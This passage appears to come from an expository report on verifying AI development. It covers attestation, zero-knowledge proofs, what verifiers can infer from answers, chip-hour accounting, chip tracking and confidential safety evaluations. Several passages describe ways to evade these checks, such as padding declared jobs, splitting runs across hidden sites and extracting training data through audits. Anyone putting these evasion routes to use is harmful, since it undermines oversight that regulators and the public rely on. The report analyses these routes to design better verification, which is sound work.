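The company gives *r* to the audit enclave, which checks that *c* matches the weights. If the company uses the same *r* for the model in service, users can still confirm that the tested and deployed models match. But they can also tell when the company replaces the model, because *c* changes. Using a new *r* for each certificate hides replacements, but then an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof has to confirm that two commitments contain the same model.

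Other hashes need the same care. If a training log contains a plain hash of each document, a publisher can hash its own books in the same format and look for matches. The matches could settle a copyright dispute, but the developer may not have meant to disclose them. Short texts are especially easy to guess. Jin and colleagues' proof that a guardrail ran contains a hash of the user's message and the reply, so anyone who obtains the proof can confirm a correct guess about a brief exchange.

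The hash of the program inside an enclave is different, because outsiders are supposed to recognise it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends letting all parties read the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file and can calculate the expected hash. The program should be a general loader that works with many models and contains no secrets. Its hash then doesn't identify the model, though an unsalted hash of the weights could if someone added it to the report.

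### The shape of proofs and logs

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that people in cryptocurrency often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is only short and quick to check. Such a proof may leak information about the hidden data, so a developer has to confirm that the proof system is zero-knowledge before using it on secret weights.

Even a true zero-knowledge proof has a visible size and structure, which can reveal details of the model's architecture that a developer wants to hide. *NanoZK* produces one proof per layer, so anyone who counts the proofs knows the number of layers. The number of rounds in a sumcheck also narrows down the size of the matrices. For example, a sumcheck with 23 rounds covers between about 4 million and 8 million terms.

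Encrypted computation has the same limitation. *Cerium* (2025) presents a system that runs a model on encrypted prompts without decrypting them. The system's guarantees don't cover the size of the input, the number of tokens generated, or the model's identity or architecture, all of which the server might infer from the computation.

Training logs reveal how long training ran. Liu and Sharma's software adds one record per step, so a chain of 500,000 records means 500,000 steps. If each batch contains 4 million tokens, the developer trained on 2 trillion tokens, a figure it may prefer to keep from competitors. A Merkle tree gives a rougher indication. To open one checkpoint, the developer supplies one hash for each level of the tree, so ten hashes mean there were at most 1,024 checkpoints. Kaizen's proof has a fixed size, so it doesn't reveal the number of steps.

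The dates of reports can also leak information. A developer that files a report whenever it starts a training run reveals each run to everyone who can see the reports arrive, even if they can't read them. Filing reports on a fixed schedule avoids this.

### Padding, batching and delay

Padding works best when it makes different things look the same. If a chatbot service rounds the length of every reply up to a multiple of 256 tokens, a 300-token reply becomes 512 tokens. An observer learns only that the real length was between 257 and 512, but the service sends 71% more data. A developer could also hide a model's depth by proving a 40-layer model with a 64-layer circuit in which the extra layers do nothing, which takes roughly 60% more work.

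Constant-rate traffic hides both length and timing, because the service sends packets of equal size at regular intervals even when it has no reply to send. McDonald and Bar Or consider this strong protection but prefer fake packets at random intervals, because a constant rate uses a lot of bandwidth and can delay replies. A service that sends 20 packets a second sends 72,000 in an hour-long session. If the model spends only three minutes of that hour replying, 95% of the packets contain only padding.

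A developer could hide busy days and the start of new projects by sending a regulator one monthly total instead of a report for each job. However, the regulator might not discover a breach for a month. The developer could also publish a salted commitment to its log every day and open the commitments at the end of the month. The regulator would still have to wait, but the developer couldn't rewrite the earlier entries.

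### Metadata that a regulator needs

A regulator that can't see a workload's content may depend on metadata to detect undeclared training. Gargiulo and Kulp propose measuring power for this purpose. According to earlier work they cite, one reading a second from the GPU's own sensors is enough to detect training. This works only if the operator is honest, because software under the operator's control could invent readings or replay old ones. A regulator-owned meter avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it, protect it from tampering and probably monitor the site.

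The measures that hide a workload from competitors can also hide it from the regulator. If a developer ran dummy calculations at all hours to conceal its schedule, the power meter might no longer show when it was training a model. One compromise would be to allow dummy traffic on the connections that leave the building but restrict dummy calculations on the GPUs. Competitors watching the network would then see steady traffic, while the regulator's meters inside the building would still record the real activity.

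The regulator's meter also creates a privacy risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other research in which physical signals revealed a network's architecture, its weights or a user's text. A regulator could therefore learn much more from a detailed recording than whether a GPU was training. Their classifier worked almost as well with about 39,000 readings a second as with 10 million, so a regulator could collect far less data. The meter could also classify the activity itself, sign a single word such as "training" or "inference", and delete the recording. The developer would then have to trust that the recording had been deleted, and the regulator would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the meter.

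A one-word answer would also make mistakes harder to investigate. If a site used 10,000 GPUs only to serve customers and the classifier got 3% of readings wrong, one round of checks would produce about 300 wrong answers. Without the recordings, the regulator would have to repeat the measurements or send an inspector.

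## What a verifier can work out from the answers it receives

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the hidden data "beyond what the claim itself reveals", in the words of *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*. That guarantee covers each claim separately, so a verifier can still learn more by combining the answers to several questions or matching them with outside records. A later change in software or policy may also let it ask questions the developer never expected. Signed reports from TEEs have the same weakness, because they too disclose the facts they certify.

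### Ten questions about one number

A yes-or-no answer gives the verifier at most one bit of information, which at best halves the range of possibilities. Suppose a developer keeps its model's size secret, and a regulator knows only that the model has fewer than 1,024 billion parameters. The true figure is 613.4 billion.

| Is the number at least … | Answer | Range left (billions) |
|---|---|---|
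| 512 billion? | Yes | 512–1,024 |
| 768 billion? | No | 512–768 |
| 640 billion? | No | 512–640 |
| 576 billion? | Yes | 576–640 |
| 608 billion? | Yes | 608–640 |
| 624 billion? | No | 608–624 |
| 616 billion? | No | 608–616 |
| 612 billion? | Yes | 612–616 |
| 614 billion? | No | 612–614 |
| 613 billion? | Yes | 613–614 |

After ten answers, the range is 1,024 times narrower. The regulator could plausibly justify any one of these questions on its own, for example by citing a reporting requirement that starts at a certain size.

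The search works because the regulator picks each threshold after seeing the previous answer. If it had to fix ten evenly spaced thresholds in advance, the answers would only place the number in one of 11 intervals, each about 93 billion wide.

*ZK-SR117* (2026), a scheme for banks to prove that their lending models meet fairness limits, includes a simple upper bound on what the answers reveal. A supervisor who checks *k* limits in each of *T* periods learns at most *k* × *T* bits. Checking five limits every month for three years would reveal at most 180 bits. The real figure is usually much lower, because a model that passes one month will probably pass the next. But the bound doesn't measure how much each bit matters, and a single bit could reveal to a rival government whether a model can help design a weapon.

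An exact score discloses more than a pass-or-fail result. A test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, so one exact score can reveal almost as much as ten yes-or-no answers. Some designs disclose the score even when the verifier only needs to know whether the model passed. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a circuit that compares the score with a threshold but also outputs the score. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor learns the model's exact loss, although it only has to check that the loss falls within an acceptable range.

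The auditor can also work out the probability the model gave to a single token. The loss on a passage is a sum over its tokens, so the auditor can submit a passage with and without its last token and subtract one loss from the other. If the losses are 5.20 and 4.51, the last token added 0.69. Since e^−0.69 is about 0.5, the model gave that token a probability of about 50%. Neither proof included this probability, and a rival with enough of these probabilities could use them to train an imitation of the model.

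*zkLLMPoT* assumes that the auditor follows the protocol but may try to recover the weights or training data from the exchange. An auditor can subtract losses without breaking the protocol, because it is allowed to choose the test sequences, and the proofs still hide everything they are supposed to hide.

### Using a test to search the training data

Because the auditor in *zkLLMPoT* chooses the test sequences, it can also try to find out whether the training data included a particular document. Models tend to predict text they were trained on unusually well, so the auditor submits the document as a test sequence and looks for a low loss. *zkLLMPoT* lists this "membership check" among its intended uses, and an author who suspects copyright infringement might welcome it. But an auditor who has permission only to measure general performance could secretly run the same check.

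A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict, as a standard legal notice would be. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a correction that subtracts the loss of a reference model:

*f*(*x*) = *L*(*x*; θ) − *L*(*x*; θ_ref),

where *x* is the document, θ is the model under test and θ_ref is the reference model. Suppose a letter from a clinic has a loss of 1.1 per token on the hidden model and 2.9 on the reference model, a difference of −1.8. A similar letter written after the training ended has losses of 2.8 and 2.9, a difference of only −0.1. The first letter was probably in the training data. *zkLLMPoT* can also prove how much a model improves on a committed reference model, so the auditor could obtain a certified version of this comparison.

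Membership inference often fails on large language models, and *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* calls the problem difficult. It works better on fine-tuned models. According to *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning makes a model memorise its examples more strongly, and the original model provides a natural reference for comparison. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) reports strong results with only a few shadow models, which an investigator trains to learn how a model behaves with and without a given text. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' letters therefore faces a greater risk from a curious auditor than a company that trains on the public internet.

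Giving the auditor only a pass or a fail would not prevent this. In the clinic example, an auditor that set the threshold at a loss of 2 would get its answer from a single pass or fail.

### Matching answers with outside records

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) warns that an evaluator may be able to reverse-engineer sensitive data from summarised results. Outside records make this easier. Suppose a hospital certifies that the 1,000 patients in its training data have an average age of 52.000. One patient asks the hospital to delete their record, and the hospital certifies a new average of 51.970 for the other 999. Anyone with both certificates can calculate

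1,000 × 52.000 − 999 × 51.970 ≈ 82.

Neither certificate mentions an individual, but somebody who knows who asked for the deletion now knows that patient's age to within about a year.

The same approach can also reveal a company's secrets. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, by a common rule of thumb. Suppose the regulator has found that a model has about 613 billion parameters, and the developer has told investors that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, its training took about 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure the developer may never have agreed to disclose.

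### Adding questions later

Once a developer has set up a system for certifying one fact, certifying another takes little extra work. In *zkLLMPoT*, a new scoring rule changes only the last part of the circuit. The researchers want to support more flexible audits, "beyond a fixed catalog" of questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the same infrastructure could run tests for any rule. This saves work, but it also removes a practical obstacle to expanding verification.

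Gloria Z considers it a "relatively small step" from proving that a chatbot keeps users' messages private to proving that it follows other policies. Besides running a safety filter, the attested program could log the computing used for each request and send flagged messages to a second private system to decide what to do about them. A government could also use the filter to enforce other rules, for example by making it flag political criticism.

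A changed hash would show that the program was different, but outsiders would need the source code to find out what had changed, and the filter's list may be secret. The hash also wouldn't reflect changes outside the program, such as a new law that lets the regulator pass its results to the police.

### Limiting what a verifier can learn

A fixed, published list of questions lets a developer calculate the maximum disclosure before it agrees to take part. If the list also fixes the thresholds, the regulator can't narrow down a number as in the parameter example. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that fixed tests require a lot of foresight, and that a developer who knows the tests can pass them while breaking the rules. If the auditor keeps the test data secret to prevent this, the developer can't tell whether it contains a document the auditor wants to look for. As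 a compromise, the auditor could commit to its test data beforehand and reveal it after the audit. The developer couldn't undo the disclosure, but it would have evidence of any misuse.

Human auditors are harder to fool if they can design new tests in response to what they find, but they need to see intermediate results to do this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests limiting how much information these results contain, or even physically isolating auditors who volunteer for it. AI auditors could do the same work and have their memories wiped afterwards. The developer would still have to make sure the final report contained only the agreed findings.

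A limit on the number of answers protects large secrets much better than small ones. A 16-gigabyte model contains 128 billion bits, so a regulator that received 1,000 one-bit answers a year would need 128 million years to collect the weights. But the same regulator would need only ten answers to find a parameter count and perhaps one to identify a training document. The limit also has to cover every verifier that might share its results, because otherwise two agencies with five questions each could find the parameter count together.

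*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* recommends differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to the answers to mask the effect of any one record. In the hospital example, deleting the record changed the average by 0.03 years, so noise larger than that would hide the patient's age. But if the verifier could ask the same question 100 times and get fresh noise each time, averaging the answers would cut the error to a tenth. The system should therefore give the same noisy answer to a repeated question, or count each repetition towards the limit. The certified program also has to generate the noise itself, because a developer who supplied it could choose a value that helped them pass.

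Noise makes compliance decisions less reliable. A model that scores 71.2% on a test with a pass mark of 70% will fail 27% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of two points. Another limitation is that differential privacy protects individual records, not facts about the whole model.

The verifier's own code can run inside an attested enclave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a program that lets the verifier's tests run the model but not read individual weights, and outputs only a pass or a fail. This limits the size of the answer, but if the tests are secret, the developer still doesn't know what the verifier learns from it.

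The enclave could prevent a regulator from adding questions on its own by rejecting any new version of the program unless both sides have signed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a similar rule for enforcement, such as shutting down chips. Requiring both signatures would work best between two states, because neither can order the other to sign, as a government could with a company in its own country. The requirement would also let a developer block an urgent security fix, and it would not cover firmware updates, which the chipmaker signs.

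### The same problem with nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner, the host, dismantles it. The host wants to prove this without revealing the design.

A verifier can check a few agreed properties. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed checks for the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and limits on its isotopes. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the thresholds are agreed, the host knows exactly which fakes would pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that the choice of properties can also reveal something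 about the design, because they have to describe real warheads. Published thresholds for AI models likewise let the party being checked know which fakes would pass, and can reveal something about the models.

Engineers designed information barriers to avoid showing the measurements. These devices measure a warhead in detail but display only a green or red light. A TEE that outputs a pass or a fail does much the same for a model. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, explain that a dishonest inspector who supplied the device could build it so that the lights showed the answer to "another question" without the host knowing. In their solution, the host runs the device inside a signal-blocking box and commits to the results without releasing them. The host then owns the device and can take it apart, and releases the results only once satisfied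 that the device was not rigged.

A developer could use the same sequence for software. It could commit to the audit result, inspect the auditor's secret test code and questions, and release the result only if it found nothing improper. The auditor would then need new questions for the next audit, and would have to treat an unjustified refusal as a failure.

Hardware is much harder to inspect. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that current techniques can't rule out hidden logic among the millions of transistors in a digital device. They built an information barrier from about 500 simple analog parts, only 15 of which handle the raw signal from the detector. Inspectors can X-ray each part or test it to destruction, although they acknowledge that somebody could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping.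 A language model couldn't run on 500 parts, but a developer might use a similarly simple device to limit how many bits leave a building.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) further develops a protocol by Glaser, Barak and Goldston that avoids recording the sensitive data. The protocol compares the inspected object with a reference warhead that the inspector trusts, such as one taken from a deployed missile.

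1. The host secretly loads several sets of neutron detectors with the opposite of the image that a genuine warhead would produce.
2. The inspector randomly decides which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the inspected object.
3. The two sides send the same number of neutrons at each object and read the detectors.

Suppose 1,200 neutrons would reach a detector with nothing in the way, and a genuine warhead lets 700 of them through. The host preloads the detector with 500 counts, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,200. A fake that lets 800 through brings it to 1,300, a difference well above the random variation of about 35. If the host preloads one set of detectors to hide the fake, the inspector may use that set on the reference warhead and discover the deception.

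A genuine warhead therefore produces 1,200 counts, within random noise, in every detector and from every angle the inspector chooses. This fits Philippe, Barak and Glaser's definition of perfect zero knowledge, under which any two objects with the required property must produce observations with the same probability distribution. In *zkLLMPoT*, two acceptable models can have different losses, and the auditor chooses the text used to compare them. Its proofs are zero-knowledge about the weights apart from the exact loss, which is public, so the auditor learns more than whether the model passed.

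In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the warhead protocol on steel and aluminium cubes hidden under a hood. A matching arrangement gave a flat result, three altered ones stood out clearly, and a fourth altered one gave a weaker signal (*p* = 0.013). The host's secrets are safe only if it follows the protocol, because a false preload can leave part of the image visible. Even an honest host can leak information if it measures the reference object imprecisely and the inspector then checks many objects. The host can prevent this by taking more measurements in advance.

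For AI models, the closest equivalent is a check that two commitments contain the same weights. If the developer is honest, the answer is yes whatever the weights are, so the regulator can repeat the check without learning more about them. A regulator could therefore audit a model thoroughly once and then mostly check whether the model in service is still the same, which would reveal little beyond when the developer replaced it.

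### How far attestation avoids the exceptional access objection

Abelson and colleagues objected to plans that would let governments read encrypted content. Attestation doesn't require any outsider to hold a key to the content, so developers and users can still delete their encryption keys after each session. A thief who steals a chip's signing key can't use it to read old conversations.

The strongest argument for attestation is that it can replace more intrusive oversight. A regulator that can check a certified test score has less need to demand the model's weights, and one that can confirm that a safety filter ran has less need to read users' messages. Gloria Z adds that outsiders could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance. If the hardware is sound, the attested program's source code is public, and anyone can reproduce its hash, a government can't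 secretly replace the program with one that copies every conversation. Under key escrow, by contrast, users can't tell when someone has used a key to read their messages.

The opposing case starts with that last condition. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify keys for Intel, AMD or NVIDIA can produce valid reports for any program without having a real chip. A thief or government with that power could fake a TEE and persuade users to send it their messages, or a developer to send it model weights. Control over firmware updates is almost as valuable to an attacker, because a malicious update could weaken the isolation while the signatures remained valid. These keys and update systems are concentrated targets of the kind Abelson and colleagues described. Confidential computing also has the complexity they warned about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55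 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware.

A legal requirement to run attested software would make these weaknesses more serious. Users might see that a program had changed, but they couldn't refuse the new version if every provider had to run it. A filter that examines every message also processes content on the government's behalf, even if no official reads the messages. Abelson and colleagues' objection applies to that arrangement almost as strongly as to key escrow.

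This objection applies much less to a certificate about a test score or a chip's firmware, because producing one doesn't involve users' messages. Attestation therefore avoids most of the objection when a law limits it to such facts, but the objection grows stronger as governments add checks on what people write. Publishing the code for each update would reveal those additions, but it would not stop a government with the legal power to require them.

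## From single claims to checks on a whole data centre

A valid certificate shows that a declared job ran as declared, but not that nothing else ran. A developer could certify every job it declares to a regulator, then train a secret model on the same chips at night or in a second data centre. Better certificates can't solve this completeness problem, because the developer chooses which jobs to declare.

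*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four colleagues, considers rules for work that uses thousands of AI chips over several months. A verifier of such rules has to establish four things:

1. Declared jobs ran as described.
2. Those jobs complied with the rules.
3. Known data centres ran no large undeclared jobs.
4. Nobody has a large hidden collection of chips.

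Signed reports, zero-knowledge proofs and training records mainly help with the first two of the four checks. But a cheat needs to get past only one check, so even perfect certificates achieve little if nobody counts the chips. A cheat could also split a violation between spare hours at a known site and a few chips at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting a lower limit for each check than for the violation as a whole, perhaps half as high.

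### A chip-hour account

A verifier can look for undeclared work much as an auditor looks for missing money. One chip available for one hour is a chip-hour. If *A* is the number of chip-hours available and *C* is the number that verified jobs account for, the unexplained remainder is

*U* = *A* − *C*.

To find *C*, the verifier converts each job's arithmetic into time:

chip-hours = *N*/(*P* × *u*),

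where *N* is the number of operations the job needed, *P* is the most a chip can do in an hour and *u* is the share of that speed the job achieved.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second. Over 30 days, they provide 7.2 million chip-hours.

| Entry | Operations | Share of top speed | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | | | 7,200,000 |
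| Training run, checked by repeating samples | 5.76 × 10²⁴ | 40% | 4,000,000 |
| Replies to customers, checked against signed logs | 7.2 × 10²³ | 10% | 2,000,000 |
| Repairs and idle time, checked with power meters | | | 500,000 |
| Unexplained | | | 700,000 |

At 40% of top speed, the chips could perform about 10²⁴ operations in the unexplained hours, a tenth of the EU's threshold for training. One month's unexplained hours are too few for a training run at that threshold, but ten months' would be enough, so the verifier has to keep a running total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that even an imperfect account is useful, because it puts an upper limit on the size of any model the developer could have trained in secret.

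The hardest figure to check is the share of top speed. It can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. If the training run above really reached 50%, it took only 3.2 million chip-hours, and the developer had another 800,000 to use for something else. Baker and colleagues recommend that the verifier assume high efficiency to rule this out. But an honest developer that reached only 40% would then have 1.5 million unexplained chip-hours instead of 700,000. The verifier could reduce such false alarms by helping the developer make its software more efficient.

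Power meters offer a partial check. The verifier can estimate the number of operations from the electricity used, but the relationship depends on the type of arithmetic, the temperature and how often the chip fetches data from memory. The verifier can also compare the pattern of power use with the one it expects from the declared jobs.

A developer could instead inflate *C* by declaring the same job twice, or by submitting code full of pointless calculations that it never ran. The verifier can search for duplicates and ask for intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues think pointless calculations would be the hardest trick to detect. Non-AI work causes a similar problem. A verifier could repeat samples of a weather simulation, for example, but it should also ask whether an AI company has a plausible reason to spend $1 billion on weather forecasting.

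The two sides need to agree beforehand what happens if too many hours remain unexplained. The verifier might first ask for clarification, then investigate a particular cluster, and finally demand that the owner pause it.

### Keeping track of the chips

The account can be no more accurate than the count of available chips. A register could list every AI chip with its owner and location, and inspectors could check a random sample. If 1% of the chips had gone missing, about 300 checks would probably detect it, as with false segments in a training record. Between visits, signal-delay checks could show roughly where the chips were.

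Sampling chips from the register can't reveal a chip that was never registered. Baker and colleagues therefore propose tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed. This is easier for new chips than for those already shipped. By one estimate they cite, NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, and a verifier would have to trace those retroactively.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many small sites that may each be hard to find. Few companies make advanced chips, so their factories are easier to watch.

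At known sites, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras that show signs of any tampering. They could also visit during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. They intend each layer, if fully developed, to be able to detect a violation on its own.

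| Layer | What could reveal undeclared work | Role of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A missing record of a job | Helpful for private tests, but not essential |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared jobs | None, and its encryption can block the taps |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated samples of jobs | More time or electricity than the declared jobs need | None |
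| Whistleblower programmes | A report from an employee | None |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers | None |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking or intercepted messages | None |

The layer inside the chips gives the most detailed view. It requires secure boot, which would allow only system software that signs a record of every job, including the code, data and model. Confidential computing would then let the verifier test the recorded material without seeing it.

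The owner must not be able to hide an unfavourable record by deleting it. Besides numbering its records, each chip could state in each one how many chip-hours were used, so that a deletion would leave some chip-hours unaccounted for. A stricter design would slow a chip down unless it regularly received a receipt for its records, but this carries the same risk of a remote shutdown as licensing. The owner might also add a chip without the logging software to a cluster where every other chip runs it, so the other chips would have to reject any chip that lacks the software.

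Network taps copy some of the data that passes between chips or servers. The fastest links are inside servers, often in proprietary parts that engineers would have to redesign to add a tap. Links between servers are easier to reach but reveal less of the computation. A tap on one of these links carrying 100 gigabytes a second would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap could keep only random samples. The verifier could repeat some of the sampled calculations, but nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

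Confidential computing makes this harder because it encrypts the traffic. The owner would have to switch it off during normal work or share the decryption keys with computers that both sides guard. Adding every available protection to a data centre could therefore stop some of the six layers from working.

A cap on network speed could make some of this analysis unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still send text replies to customers, but it couldn't exchange enough data with other groups to take part efficiently in a large training run. The verifier would need access to the building to check the cap, but wouldn't need access to the code.

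For methods that work outside the chip, Baker and colleagues replace confidential computing with a "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the prover controls the room around them and limits what leaves it. The prover can then submit weights and data for testing without relying on an enclave.

The other three layers depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Hiding a large violation would require many people to keep quiet. An engineer may not know that a project is illegal but may remember that a cluster was busy in a month when the company declared it idle. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the relevant declarations in private. Every selected employee would regularly visit an office secured by the verifier, so that the employer couldn't identify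 a whistleblower from the visit.

A government could still give secret work to a small, loyal team, and automation will reduce the number of people the work needs. Intelligence agencies can operate without the other state's cooperation, but their evidence is harder to share with third parties.

### Which methods are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods by how close they were to use. "Near-term" means a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

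| What a regulator wants to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| How many chip-hours a cloud customer used | Billing and equipment records | Available now |
| Whether a cooperative customer was training a model | Classifying jobs by power, network and chip use | Available now |
| The same for a customer trying to hide it | More robust classification | Near-term |
| Who rented the chips | Identity checks on customers | Near-term |
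| Whether a site might contain a large cluster | Power monitoring | Available now, but imprecise |
| How many operations a chip performed | A secure meter in or beside the chip | Needs research |

The classifiers recognised training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody had systematically tested them against customers who disguised their work. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only a single GPU, so their result doesn't provide that rate for a whole data centre.

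Secure meters and cryptographic proofs of training are among the methods a treaty would need most, but they are also among the least developed. NVIDIA's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them, so a dishonest owner might alter the results. Ansari cites estimates that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years. By then, other countries may make more of the world's advanced chips, in which case the cooperation of a few companies would no longer be enough.

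Inference, the use of a finished model, matters as well as training. Developers can make a smaller model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, and the EU's training threshold doesn't count any of that computing. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods for governing inference.

Fifteen of the 20 methods received the top rating for readiness. That rating means only that a major provider already sells or uses technology that the method could be built on, so the contrast with the April results is less encouraging than it sounds. None of the 20 was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that ran the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, although controls on the platform around it may survive. A second rater checked seven ratings and agreed exactly on five.

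Cloud companies already record their customers' chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power use, but each company sees only its own part, so a customer that splits a job among several providers may not stand out to any of them. Customers can learn much less about a provider. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out confidential machines with H100s that can produce signed reports, and some providers may offer such reports to people who only send prompts. Neither kind of customer can use these reports to find out what the provider runs on its other chips.

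### Testing a model that neither side shares

Confidential safety tests have progressed further than checks on whole data centres. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried one with Anthropic and the software developer OpenMined. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as a rehearsal of how two organisations could agree on a test.

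The test used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's secret questions. Each side kept its real file on its own server and gave the other a made-up version in the same format. A researcher used the made-up files to write the test code, which both sides reviewed and approved. They then encrypted the real files and sent them to an enclave on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the model on the questions, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

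The procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Most of the time went to agreeing on the test, which faster chips wouldn't speed up. Participants wanted a simple sign that the system was secure, like the padlock in a web browser, instead of so much technical detail.

OpenMined acknowledges that both the model and the questions were public, so the pilot didn't protect any real secrets. The model's architecture was visible too. The team also warned that a cluster of enclaves might leak information through the timing of messages between GPUs.

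The 2026 test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite involved real secrets on both sides. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google didn't want to reveal all of its code for running the model, so an evaluator couldn't be sure that the code wouldn't copy the prompts out of the enclave. In the paper's solution, each side can black out parts of its code, and the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out.

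The team couldn't apply this fully to Gemini, because the model relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI, one of the evaluators, accepted that only Google could inspect some of the code. Google also signed and verified the attestation report for its own cloud. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but couldn't rebuild an identical copy to confirm its hash.

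These compromises may suit organisations that already trust each other to some extent. The setup protected the evaluators' prompts much better than an ordinary connection to Google's model would have. But the test used a single H100, and Trask and colleagues leave clusters of many servers to future work. The US government's standards agency, NIST, reports in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to research such methods with OpenMined.

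### When neither state trusts the other's chips

Trask and colleagues say an enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not working together against the user. In an agreement between the US and China, either government might be able to order its companies to collude.

Suppose China declares a data centre full of Huawei chips. If Huawei certifies the chips' signing keys, the US would doubt the certificates, because Huawei could also certify machines that only imitate its chips. China would have the same doubt about NVIDIA chips in an American data centre. If the Chinese site used NVIDIA chips instead, the US might trust the manufacturer, but the data centre's owner could still try to extract the keys, and China might fear tracking or a remote shutdown.

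Joint inspection could reduce these doubts. Inspectors would pick chips at random, remove their layers one at a time, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the scans with the declared design. They would also check the design itself for hidden functions. The inspection destroys the chips, so a sample of 300 would cost $9 million before any laboratory work, at the $30,000 price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. The designer would also have to disclose trade secrets. If the inspectors found a flaw that no update could fix, replacing 4 million chips at that price would cost $120 billion.

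Inspecting a simple device is much easier. The two states could jointly develop a power meter or network tap, publish its design and install it at sites in both countries. Owners could take apart a random sample to look for spying equipment, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. The devices wouldn't need an internet connection, because inspectors could read them on site while the owner watched. Unlike a security feature inside a chip, they could work with chips already in use. However, precise measurements might require one device per chip, and so millions in total. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but leave more chip-hours unexplained.

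Scher and Thiergart also describe a more capable device, a secure processor attached to an AI chip. It could take memory snapshots of the kind Shavit proposed, and opening its case might destroy the chip. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. O'Gara and colleagues still consider protection against tampering by a state to be an open problem. Ansari argues that an agreement only needs tampering to leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections.

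Combining several imperfect methods can also make a secret training run harder to hide. Suppose chip records, power meters and whistleblowers each have a 30% chance of missing such a run. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if the run uses unregistered chips, the records and the meters will both miss it for the same reason. States should therefore choose methods with different weaknesses. A power meter, for example, still measures a cluster's electricity use when the chips have a design flaw or the staff are too loyal to report the run. An attempt to rig the chips or meters would also involve more people who might report it.

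An agreement signed in the next few years would have to start with the simpler methods. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology, since inspectors could begin counting chips immediately. Meters and repeated samples could follow while engineers developed more secure chips. Baker and colleagues expect rough measurements to be most useful early on, because better chips and algorithms will let a cheat do more with the same number of unexplained chip-hours.
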